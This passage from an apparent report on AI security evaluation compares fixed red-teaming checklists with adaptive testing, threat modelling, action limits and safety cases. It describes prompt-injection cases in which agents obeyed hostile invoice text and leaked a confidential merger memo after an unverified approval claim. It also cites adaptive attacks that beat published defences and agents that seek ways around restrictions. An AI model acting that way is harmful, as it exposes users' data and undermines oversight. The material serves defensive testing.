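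The other problem is that a fixed test set doesn't sample an attacker's choices, and no number of tests can fix that. A polling company can estimate an election result from 1,000 voters because it picks them from the population that will vote, but nobody can pick test emails at random from the attacks that criminals will invent next year. Attackers also don't choose at random. If the assistant obeys any instruction written in Welsh, and fails only the one test email in 200 that is in Welsh, its measured failure rate is 0.5%. But an attacker who discovers this will write every email in Welsh and succeed every time.

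### Testing the testing tools

When a tool finds nothing, the product may be secure or the tool may be weak. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by testing the tools themselves. They wrote 46 scenarios for ten open-source agent applications, including a coding agent, a banking assistant and an email agent. Each scenario has a rule the application must not break, such as keeping a customer's orders private, and a limit on what the attacker may do, such as posting one product review.

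They then had four red-teaming services, Promptfoo, DeepTeam, PyRIT and Dreadnode, attack the application. Each service attempted every scenario three times, for 552 runs in total, and the researchers reset the application before each attempt. A separate program, rather than the services' own graders, checked the application's records to see whether the violation had happened, for instance by searching outgoing email for customer data.

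| Service | Successful runs, out of 138 | Success rate | Scenarios broken, out of 46 | Missed, though another service broke them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | 35 | 25.4% | 15 | 3 |
| Dreadnode | 35 | 25.4% | 15 | 3 |
| Promptfoo | 35 | 25.4% | 14 | 4 |
| DeepTeam | 29 | 21.0% | 12 | 6 |

Together, the four services broke 18 scenarios, and all four broke the same 12. Using several services helped a little, but they mostly found the same weaknesses.

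The services together found weaknesses in 18 of the 46 scenarios, but nobody knows how many of the other 28 were breakable. Their joint detection rate could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if all 28 were breakable, to 100%, if none were. A researcher could measure the rate by planting a known number of flaws.

The last column of the table is more useful, because the weaknesses in it certainly existed. A company that used only DeepTeam would have had three clean runs on each of six scenarios that another service broke. In most of those six, the other services weren't reliable either, and four of the 18 broken scenarios were broken in only one run. Twelve attempts per scenario are also too few to find rare failures. If an attack had a 10% chance of working each time, all 12 attempts would fail 28% of the time.

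The email agent, Inbox Zero, is the closest to the bank's mail assistant. All 12 runs made it send phishing emails, and 11 made it leak secrets from the user's mail. The third scenario involved private entries in its knowledge base, and only one run, by Dreadnode, succeeded, so customers of the other three services would have seen no failure in that row.

These results are probably worse than a current product would get. Inbox Zero ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, and two of the ten applications used Claude Haiku 4.5. But the attackers could send at most ten messages in a conversation, or plant one piece of hostile content. They all used GPT models, because Zhou and colleagues found that some newer models may refuse to write attacks. Criminals can ignore these limits and use models that don't refuse.

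No service carried out a successful attack in any of the 14 scenarios in the banking, smart home and server administration applications. In one banking run, however, Promptfoo hid an instruction in an invoice, and the assistant followed it by choosing the attacker as the payee. The assistant then asked the user to confirm the payment, and the run ended there. Because no money had moved, the attack was correctly counted as a failure under the scenario's definition, but a busy user might have clicked "yes". A report that recorded only passes and fails would not show that the payment needed only the user's confirmation to go through.

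Zhou and colleagues take a run without a violation in their own tests to mean only that the service "did not demonstrate the specified attack under the tested conditions". They explicitly don't conclude that the agent is secure.

### When the attacker adapts

The test inputs in a preset often stay the same whatever the target does, whereas an adaptive attacker changes approach in response to the defence. One GreyZone case study shows why this matters. It involves Clawith, an office application in which an agent called Morty helps the members of a group chat. A second agent, which ordinary members can't contact, has a confidential memo about a company merger.

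Promptfoo, posing as an ordinary member called Alice, asked Morty for the figures in the memo. Morty refused, and kept refusing when Alice asked for less, but it mentioned that she would need clearance. In the fourth message, Alice claimed that the project lead had approved her request and quoted the supposed approval. Morty accepted this without checking, but it couldn't find the second agent. In the fifth message, Alice told it to contact that agent directly. Morty did so, received all three confidential details and posted them in the group chat.

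A test that sent only Alice's first message would have recorded a pass. In the main evaluation, Promptfoo did not succeed on this scenario in any of its three attempts, so its success apparently came from a further run, perhaps with different settings. The bank could therefore have received either a pass or a fail for the same agent, tested with the same tool.

Even a refusal can help an attacker. In another case study, Promptfoo asked a coding agent for a secret key. The agent didn't disclose it in any of its ten replies, so it passed the test. But it agreed to try the key on a server and report the error, which Promptfoo then used as an excuse to ask for more. An attacker with a larger budget could have continued from there.

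Published defences have done much worse against adaptive attacks than in their original tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). The originally reported attack success rates were close to zero for most of them. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. A supplier that had bought one of these defences and repeated the original tests could truthfully have filled in a green cell.

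The 90% figure shows that a defence's score on a fixed test can be almost useless for predicting how well it resists somebody who studies the defence. The figure doesn't predict the results of ordinary attacks, because the researchers had expertise and time that most criminals lack.

Srivastava and colleagues review other studies with findings similar to those of Nasr and colleagues. In one, attackers who disguised their text got past widely used filters up to 100% of the time. That figure is the attackers' best result, not their average, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds. In another, a system that wrote new tests as it went found substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed test suites did.

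### Security theater and cheap tests

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made a broader version of this complaint in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), before most of these tools could test agents. They found that AI companies and researchers used "red teaming" for activities with different purposes, targets, resources and consequences, and that the purpose was often vague. They thought red teaming could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to security theater, which makes people feel safe without protecting them much. They proposed a set of questions for anyone planning such an exercise.

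Tools have since become more specific. A GreyZone scenario, for instance, specifies what the attacker wants, what it may do and what counts as success. But mapping a test to a list category can make the result vague again in a way that is harder to notice. A reader told "We red-teamed the assistant" may ask how, but may accept "We tested LLM01 and passed" without asking, even though it leaves out who attacked, how often, by what route and with what knowledge of the defences. Presenting such a pass as proof of security is an example of coverage theater.

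The best defence of mapped tests is that they are cheap and catch known mistakes. Zhou and colleagues estimate that PyRIT's average run used between half a cent and two cents' worth of tokens. Across the four services, the average run took between about one minute and just over two. At that price, 300 attacks would cost the maker of the mail assistant less than $6, plus the cost of running the assistant. An expert red team would cost thousands of times as much, so a small company could not hire one after every prompt change.

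A failed test is also much better evidence than a passed one. If a hostile email makes the assistant forward a client's message and the mail server's records confirm it, the bank knows the assistant can leak messages, regardless of the test's category or whether the test set was representative. The maker then has a specific flaw to fix, which it might never have found without the preset.

The documentation for Strands Agents warns that a clean run is "not a safety certificate", because the result depends on the attacks, the test cases and the grader. It also advises developers to keep every successful attack and rerun it after each change to a prompt or tool, to catch regressions, which are old faults that return after another change.

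The three emails that fooled the mail assistant in the maker's earlier tests would be ideal for this. The maker fixes the problem, keeps the emails and sends them again whenever it updates the model. The statistical objections mostly don't apply here, because the maker only needs to find out whether three known attacks work again, rather than estimate how the assistant would handle every possible attack.

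It should still send each email more than once. If an update made one of them work half the time, a single test would miss the regression half the time, but five tests would miss it only about 3% of the time.

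## Which ways of working keep up better than a fixed list?

The maker of the mail assistant can resend its three old emails to check whether an old fault has returned, but this doesn't show whether the assistant resists attacks invented since. Several other ways of working promise to keep up better. They differ mainly in what triggers a change in the security work.

| Way of working | What prompts a change | Main cost |
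|---|---|---|
| Faster editions | The publisher's next release | Results from different dates are hard to compare |
| Better records | A new mechanism or a new test | Customers can see the gaps |
| Threat modelling | A change to the product | Skilled people's time |
| Limiting what a fooled model can do | A new tool or permission | The product does less |
| Adaptive red teaming | The result of the last test | Many model calls, and results that depend on the attacking model |
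| Safety cases | Evidence against a claim | Expert writers and reviewers |
| Automated compliance checks | Somebody updates the rules | Writing and maintaining the rules |

### Faster editions

The most obvious remedy is to publish more often, as MITRE does with ATLAS. OWASP has gone further with a separate project, the AI Exchange, which offers 384 pages of "constantly-evolving" guidance on threats, controls and testing. OWASP says the project shaped the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act, so some of its advice ends up in documents that change much more slowly.

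Guidance that can change at any time is useful to engineers but awkward to cite in a contract. If the bank requires a supplier to "follow the AI Exchange", the two of them need to agree on which date's version applies or keep a copy. The guidance is also 384 pages long, which is a lot to read for a company that chose the Top 10 because it was short.

AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, combines more than 50 safeguards in six domains with outside testing every quarter and certification every year, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. The consortium's members include Salesforce and JP Morgan. arc42's *AIUC-1* cautions that the standard is a commercial initiative driven by one small company. A small company can probably revise a standard faster than an international committee, but its customers depend on that company's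 judgment and survival.

With quarterly tests, the next round comes six weeks on average after a new attack appears, compared with six months under an annual audit. More frequent testing helps only if the testers keep changing their attacks. Sending the same 300 emails four times a year would mostly catch regressions.

Frequent editions also make scores harder to compare. Suppose the mail assistant meets 46 of 50 safeguards in the spring (92%). The summer edition adds six safeguards, and the assistant meets two of them, for a total of 48 out of 56 (86%). The score has fallen although the assistant is no worse. The certifier could avoid this by also reporting the unchanged result for the original 50 safeguards.

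Mappings between frameworks go out of date just as quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, compared the 247 controls in its AI framework with AIUC-1's edition for the second quarter of 2026, and somebody has to check all 247 comparisons again whenever AIUC-1 changes. The Alliance recorded a full gap for 104 controls (42%) but rated the alignment "High", with four stars out of five. ISO/IEC 42001 got the same four stars with a full gap for only five controls (2%), so the counts are a better guide than the stars.

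### Records that show the gaps

Better records don't require a new standard. The supplier can keep using OWASP's list if it records which edition it used, which mechanisms it tested, and what it left out. For prompt injection under the 2026 edition, its record might look like this:

| Mechanism | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in an email's text | 200 emails, each in a new session | 3 failures |
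| Hidden instruction in an attachment | 100 attachments | No failures |
| False memory planted by an email | None | Not tested |
| Hostile description of an add-on tool | None | Not tested |

The supplier has covered the category but only two of its four mechanisms, which a green cell would have hidden.

Eticas keeps its records in roughly this way, including the empty slot for leaks between customers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give each mechanism a permanent identifier, so a second auditor can design a different test for the same mechanism and compare the results. Each complete entry also specifies the metric, the severity thresholds and the kind of data the auditor needs. Auditors can then reuse the definitions and spend their time on the particular system.

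For now, other auditors can copy the format more easily than the content, because Eticas has published 32 of its 70 risk entries and keeps the mechanisms private except in its worked examples. Those examples show that the method can turn a risk into a grade, but not that Eticas's clients have fewer security failures.

An honest supplier may also lose business because its table shows two gaps, while a competitor can leave out the rows it didn't test. The bank can remove the incentive to leave out rows by sending every supplier the same list of mechanisms and asking for a result or "not tested" in each row. The list will still omit any mechanism that nobody has thought of.

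### Starting from the system

In threat modelling, a team starts from its own product and works out how somebody could misuse it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of research on attacks against agents, begins with what is worth protecting, who might attack it, and where untrusted material enters. It sorts attacks into types and maps them to OWASP and ATLAS only after that.

The review assumes that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The team therefore doesn't have to guess which wording will work and can trace what would happen if the model obeyed.

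Suppose the mail assistant can read messages, save memories, draft replies and send them. The maker's team might work through it like this:

1. **List the assets.** These include clients' messages, the assistant's login to the mail service, and any money that clerks might move because of what the assistant tells them.
2. **List the permissions.** The assistant has four: read, remember, draft and send.
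3. **List the untrusted inputs.** There are five: email text, attachments, calendar invitations, descriptions of add-on tools, and memories that an earlier message may have corrupted.
4. **Combine them.** Five inputs and four permissions make 20 combinations. For each one, the team asks which asset a hostile input could damage.
5. **Choose a control and a test** for every combination that could do serious harm.

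Four of the 20 combinations might produce these results:

| Input and permission | What could happen | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email text, send | The assistant forwards client messages to a stranger | The mail service rejects unapproved outside addresses | Order the assistant to send to a new address |
| Attachment, remember | A false memory makes it treat a fraudster's address as a client's | It can't save memories while it reads outside mail | Plant a memory, then start a new session |
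| Tool description, read | An add-on obtains the whole mailbox | The add-on receives one message at a time | Install an add-on that asks for everything |
| Email text, draft | A reply repeats a fraudster's bank details | A clerk confirms new details by phone | Send a fake change of account |

The team consults the published lists last, to check for anything it forgot. For instance, none of the 20 combinations deals with cost, but the entry on unbounded consumption might prompt somebody to ask what happens when one email arrives with 5,000 attachments.

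This approach keeps up with the product because changes to the product prompt the work. If the maker later lets the assistant pay invoices, the team has five new combinations to examine before the release and doesn't need to wait for OWASP to publish an entry on invoice payments. New attacks also matter less, because even a cleverer hostile email has to use one of the permissions on the team's list.

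The OWASP mapping in Dehghantanha's review has become outdated faster than its reasoning. The mapping labels unbounded consumption LLM10, the number from OWASP's previous edition. But the review also describes an attack in which a coding assistant reads a project's introductory file, finds an instruction to download a malicious program, and runs it. A team can learn from those steps whatever number OWASP gives the attack.

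Threat modelling needs people who understand both the product and the attacks, and a team can easily overlook an input it takes for granted. Buyers will also find the results hard to compare, since every supplier will structure its document differently. There is less evidence for the method than one might expect from its popularity among security engineers, because Dehghantanha's review organises known attacks and doesn't compare teams that model threats with teams that don't.

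### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Several of the controls in that example work even after the model has followed the attacker's instructions. In OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list, Steve Wilson argued for "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

Permissions are much easier to list than attacks. Attackers can word a hostile email in endless ways, but the mail assistant has only one way to send a message. If the mail service rejects unapproved outside addresses, it will still do so when the instruction comes from an attack invented in 2028.

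The OWASP GenAI Security Project now has a standard for building such limits into agents, the *Agent Control Standard (ACS)*. It defines how an agent platform should provide hooks, which are points where other software can step in and apply a policy. A company should then be able to write a policy once and use it with agents on different platforms. NHIMG, a site about the security of software accounts, lists hooks for when a session starts and when the agent calls a tool, reads or writes memory, or starts another agent.

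When the mail assistant tries to send a message, for example, the hook passes the request to the policy, which checks the address and can stop the message before it leaves the bank. The standard also provides for a log of the agent's decisions and an inventory that changes as the agent gains tools or memory. The inventory matters because a policy written for four permissions may not cover a fifth.

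The standard is very new. NHIMG describes version 0.1.0, and the launch announcement, which gives Zenity as the press contact, dates from May 2026. The specification and tools are open source. Microsoft has also published an Agent Control Specification, which has the same initials, ACS. Microsoft complains that companies scatter their rules across system prompts, application code, filters and policy engines, but having two competing specifications may not help much. Buyers should ask suppliers which ACS they mean.

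Limits on actions still require someone to anticipate every route by which data can leave. If the mail program automatically loads images, a summary containing an image link could send information to an attacker without using the "send" permission. A policy that checked the agent's requests wouldn't have stopped the Postmark add-on either, because each request was for an ordinary email.

A policy can also allow a harmful use of a legitimate permission. The assistant might send one client's account details to another client whose address the bank has approved. It might also do damage without acting itself, by falsely telling a clerk that a supplier has changed its bank account. The agent may also look for a way around the restriction, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. The maker therefore needs to test the limits as well as write them. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's guide for developers,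 *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (November 2026), covers assurance testing alongside access controls and runtime protection.

The main drawback is inconvenience. A clerk who writes to a new client will have to wait for somebody to approve the address, and after repeated delays the bank may be tempted to loosen the rule. But the case for this approach doesn't depend on the new standard succeeding. In the GreyZone tests, a simple confirmation step was enough to hold up the banking assistant's payment to an attacker.

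### Red teaming that learns from each test

A team can also change its tests in response to what it finds. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, automated this with three models. A "Challenger" writes a test, the "Target" answers it or acts on it, and a "Judge" decides whether the Target failed. The software saves the result and uses it to choose the next test. When the Target is an agent, it works with simulated tools, so any email it sends is not delivered.

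CART starts by testing each of 12 risk categories. Later it has to divide its remaining tests between known weaknesses and categories it has barely explored. It does this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for making such choices. For each category, the software draws a random number from a distribution that depends on the results so far:

draw ~ Beta(failures + 1, passes + 1)

CART then tests the category with the highest draw. Suppose an agent has failed four of ten tests for prompt injection, passed its only test for taking on excessive permissions, and passed all 20 tests for refusing harmless requests. If each were compared with prompt injection alone, excessive permissions would get the higher draw about 36% of the time, and refusing harmless requests about 0.2% of the time. CART therefore concentrates on the known weakness without neglecting a category because of one lucky pass.

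The Challenger must also vary the tests, for instance by changing the language, the setting or the supposed user's job. Otherwise, it might find one successful trick and submit 500 versions of it.

Published lists can still supply test cases. CART draws on 4,090 stored cases, including 57 from ATLAS and ten from OWASP, and by default requests one every fourth test. Zhang and colleagues compared CART with replaying the stored prompts on seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. CART found a higher failure rate and a higher average risk for every model with a baseline. The difference was largest for agents, where replaying found almost no failures.

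This is good evidence that a clean result on fixed prompts can hide weaknesses, but the two failure rates aren't directly comparable. CART is designed to return to categories where the model has failed, so its rate will be higher than the rate in ordinary use. It also tests for problems the stored prompts may not cover. When it started from well-known benchmarks of harmful requests, it found high failure rates for invented facts and excessive refusals, and one of the lowest for jailbreaks, so some of the extra failures would matter little to a security team. Zhang and colleagues report no confidence intervals and treat the differences as descriptive.

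The choice of attacking model made a large difference. A separate experiment kept Kimi K2.6 as the Target and tested all 49 combinations of seven Challengers and seven Judges. The table shows some of the failure rates.

| Challenger | Lowest rate with any Judge | Highest rate with any Judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 27.7% | 77.0% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.3% | 38.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1% | 22.0% | 12.7% |
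| None, stored prompts only | 0.0% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The same Target could get a failure rate of 8.1% or 77.0%, depending on which models played Challenger and Judge. The Challenger accounted for 73.9% of the variation, the Judge for 5.6%, and the particular pairing for the rest, though each pairing had only one run. A supplier that wanted a flattering report could choose a weak Challenger and still describe its testing as adaptive, so the bank should ask which models played each part.

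Weak judging is less likely to explain these results. Six other models reviewed 282 of the Judge's decisions in one run and agreed with it in 98.9% of their 1,692 reviews. But the reviewers were all language models and could share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't replace human review.

Each round needs about three model calls, so a run of 3,200 rounds takes about 9,600 calls, plus any tool steps or retries. The rounds must happen in order because each test depends on the previous result. Two runs can take different paths, which makes before-and-after comparisons difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping fixed tests for comparison and using adaptive ones for discovery.

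CART also adapts within limits that people have set. It can find a new way to make an agent misuse its permissions, but it won't add a thirteenth risk category on its own. Imitation tools can't reveal every fault in the real mail service either. An adaptive test started in 2026 could also become outdated, even though its prompts would keep changing.

### Safety cases

The bank cannot judge from any one of these tests alone whether the assistant is safe enough to use. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence to a stated claim about risk. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI wants to use them for AI.

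OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such a run, a developer trains one of its most advanced models by rewarding successful behaviour. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new levels of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

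A safety case also has to change as a model moves towards release, because the safeguards change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out different safeguards for each stage: sandboxes that contain the model during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use it, and protection against misuse and misalignment once the public has access. An argument that relied on the sandbox would no longer hold once the model left it.

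A safety case for the mail assistant could start with the claim that no incoming email can make the assistant send a client's data outside the bank without a clerk's informed approval. Whoever writes the case would divide that claim into parts and support each with evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Data can leave only through the mail service | A review of the code and network settings | An image link might provide another route |
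| The mail service sends nothing without approval | Tests with forged and missing approvals | An add-on could copy an approved message |
| Clerks understand what they approve | A trial with realistic drafts | Clerks may behave differently on a busy day |

The bank can now disagree with a particular part of the argument. It might accept the first two parts and reject the third because the trial lasted only an hour. It would also know which discoveries should reopen the argument. For example, if somebody discovers that image links can carry data, the first part fails, even if every test in the original file passed.

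A safety case can still become another form to fill in. Once a reviewer has accepted one, its headings are easy to reuse for the next product. A writer on a tight deadline may choose claims for which evidence already exists, copy last year's argument, and attach 300 tests that found no problems without explaining why they support the claims. The reviewer may then check only that every section is filled in.

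Safety-critical industries have sometimes produced safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe, without properly checking that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but a public review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had largely treated the work as paperwork.

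One defence is to pay someone to attack the safety case's argument. That person should be able to delay a release, and the safety case should include the best objection they found and the developer's reply. This makes a safety case expensive, so it suits a frontier developer or a large bank deploying a payment agent better than a startup building its first mail assistant. If a developer reviews its own safety cases, outsiders also have to trust that its reviewers can refuse to approve them.

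### Automated compliance checks

Software can take over some of the judgments that make assessments slow and inconsistent. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) turns part of ATLAS into rules that a computer can run. An assessor first examines evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each security control from 0 to 3. The software then combines these scores with a saved copy of ATLAS to rate how feasible each attack technique is, also from 0 to 3.

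Two assessors who enter the same scores always get the same result, and a reader can trace that result to the evidence. Huang and colleagues also proved some properties of the rules, including that a stronger control never makes an attack look more feasible.

Huang and colleagues tried the system on five open-source projects, then raised the scores of selected controls to the maximum. For KServe, which runs AI models on servers, the overall index fell from 198 to 184, and the number of techniques in the lowest feasibility band rose from two to nine. The worst technique stayed as feasible as before because the improvements didn't include the controls against it, which is a useful warning to companies that fix whatever is easiest. The lower index is less informative, since the proof already guaranteed that better scores couldn't raise it. Huang and colleagues don't claim to predict attacks.

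*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the travel technology company Amadeus that reads answers to questionnaires about the EU AI Act and automatically sorts any shortcomings into fixed types. For example, it can distinguish a company that never chose an accuracy threshold from one that chose a threshold but doesn't monitor the live product. A simple checklist might mark both as non-compliant, although they need different fixes.

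The system combines keyword rules with a language model for unclear answers. Driouich and colleagues tested it on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 shortcomings. It scored 0.831 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative. The result is promising, but the test was small and included only 15 of the taxonomy's 20 types of shortcoming.

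The system was perfect at checking the six-month log retention requirement because it only had to compare six months with the number in the company's answer. If the maker of the mail assistant wrote "12 months" but deleted its logs every Friday, the system would find no problem. It also flags missing adversarial testing, including tests for prompt injection, but it doesn't run any tests itself.

Both systems make judgments repeatable, but they don't keep the underlying list current. If MITRE adds a technique, Huang and colleagues' software will give the same results as before until someone updates the saved copy and connects the new technique to the right controls. The old copy is still useful for comparing a product before and after a change, so a team could run both copies for a while, as long as it labels which copy produced each result.

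### What independent assessors still lack

Most of these approaches need an outsider who can tell good evidence from bad. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should work on. In the experts' ranking by importance, better protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems came seventh.

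Organisations and regulators already have plenty of standards, but Gekker and colleagues argue that they lack practical ways to verify whether a company follows them. The field hasn't agreed on what to test, and many attacks specific to AI still have no reliable testing tools, some of which will require research breakthroughs. Assessors therefore can't yet deliver a complete audit, and Gekker and colleagues recommend admitting which properties nobody can measure yet.

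Assessors also need rules that protect their independence. Gekker and colleagues suggest separating audits from consulting, rotating the assessors and letting government make spot checks. These would address some of the pressures that the professionals in Ireland and the UK described. Gekker and colleagues also cite American nuclear power as an example of continuous oversight, with at least two government inspectors working full-time at each reactor site. That would be far too much for a mail assistant, but it might make sense for a company training the most capable models.

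The agenda also has conflicts of interest, which it discloses at length. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and security audits, and two of them co-founded it. RAND, a research organisation that employs several of the other authors, had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The experts' ranking is still a set of opinions, and a group with so many security specialists was likely to want more security assessment. They also ranked a standard taxonomy among the ten most cost-effective projects, so they evidently don't see shared categories as an obstacle to better testing.

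Research into whether assessments work may be the most useful item on the agenda. Gekker and colleagues want to know whether assessors find real vulnerabilities, whether two assessors reach the same result, and whether companies that score well have fewer security incidents. Answering the last question would require incident records from companies with good scores and companies with bad ones, and the latter have little reason to share their records.
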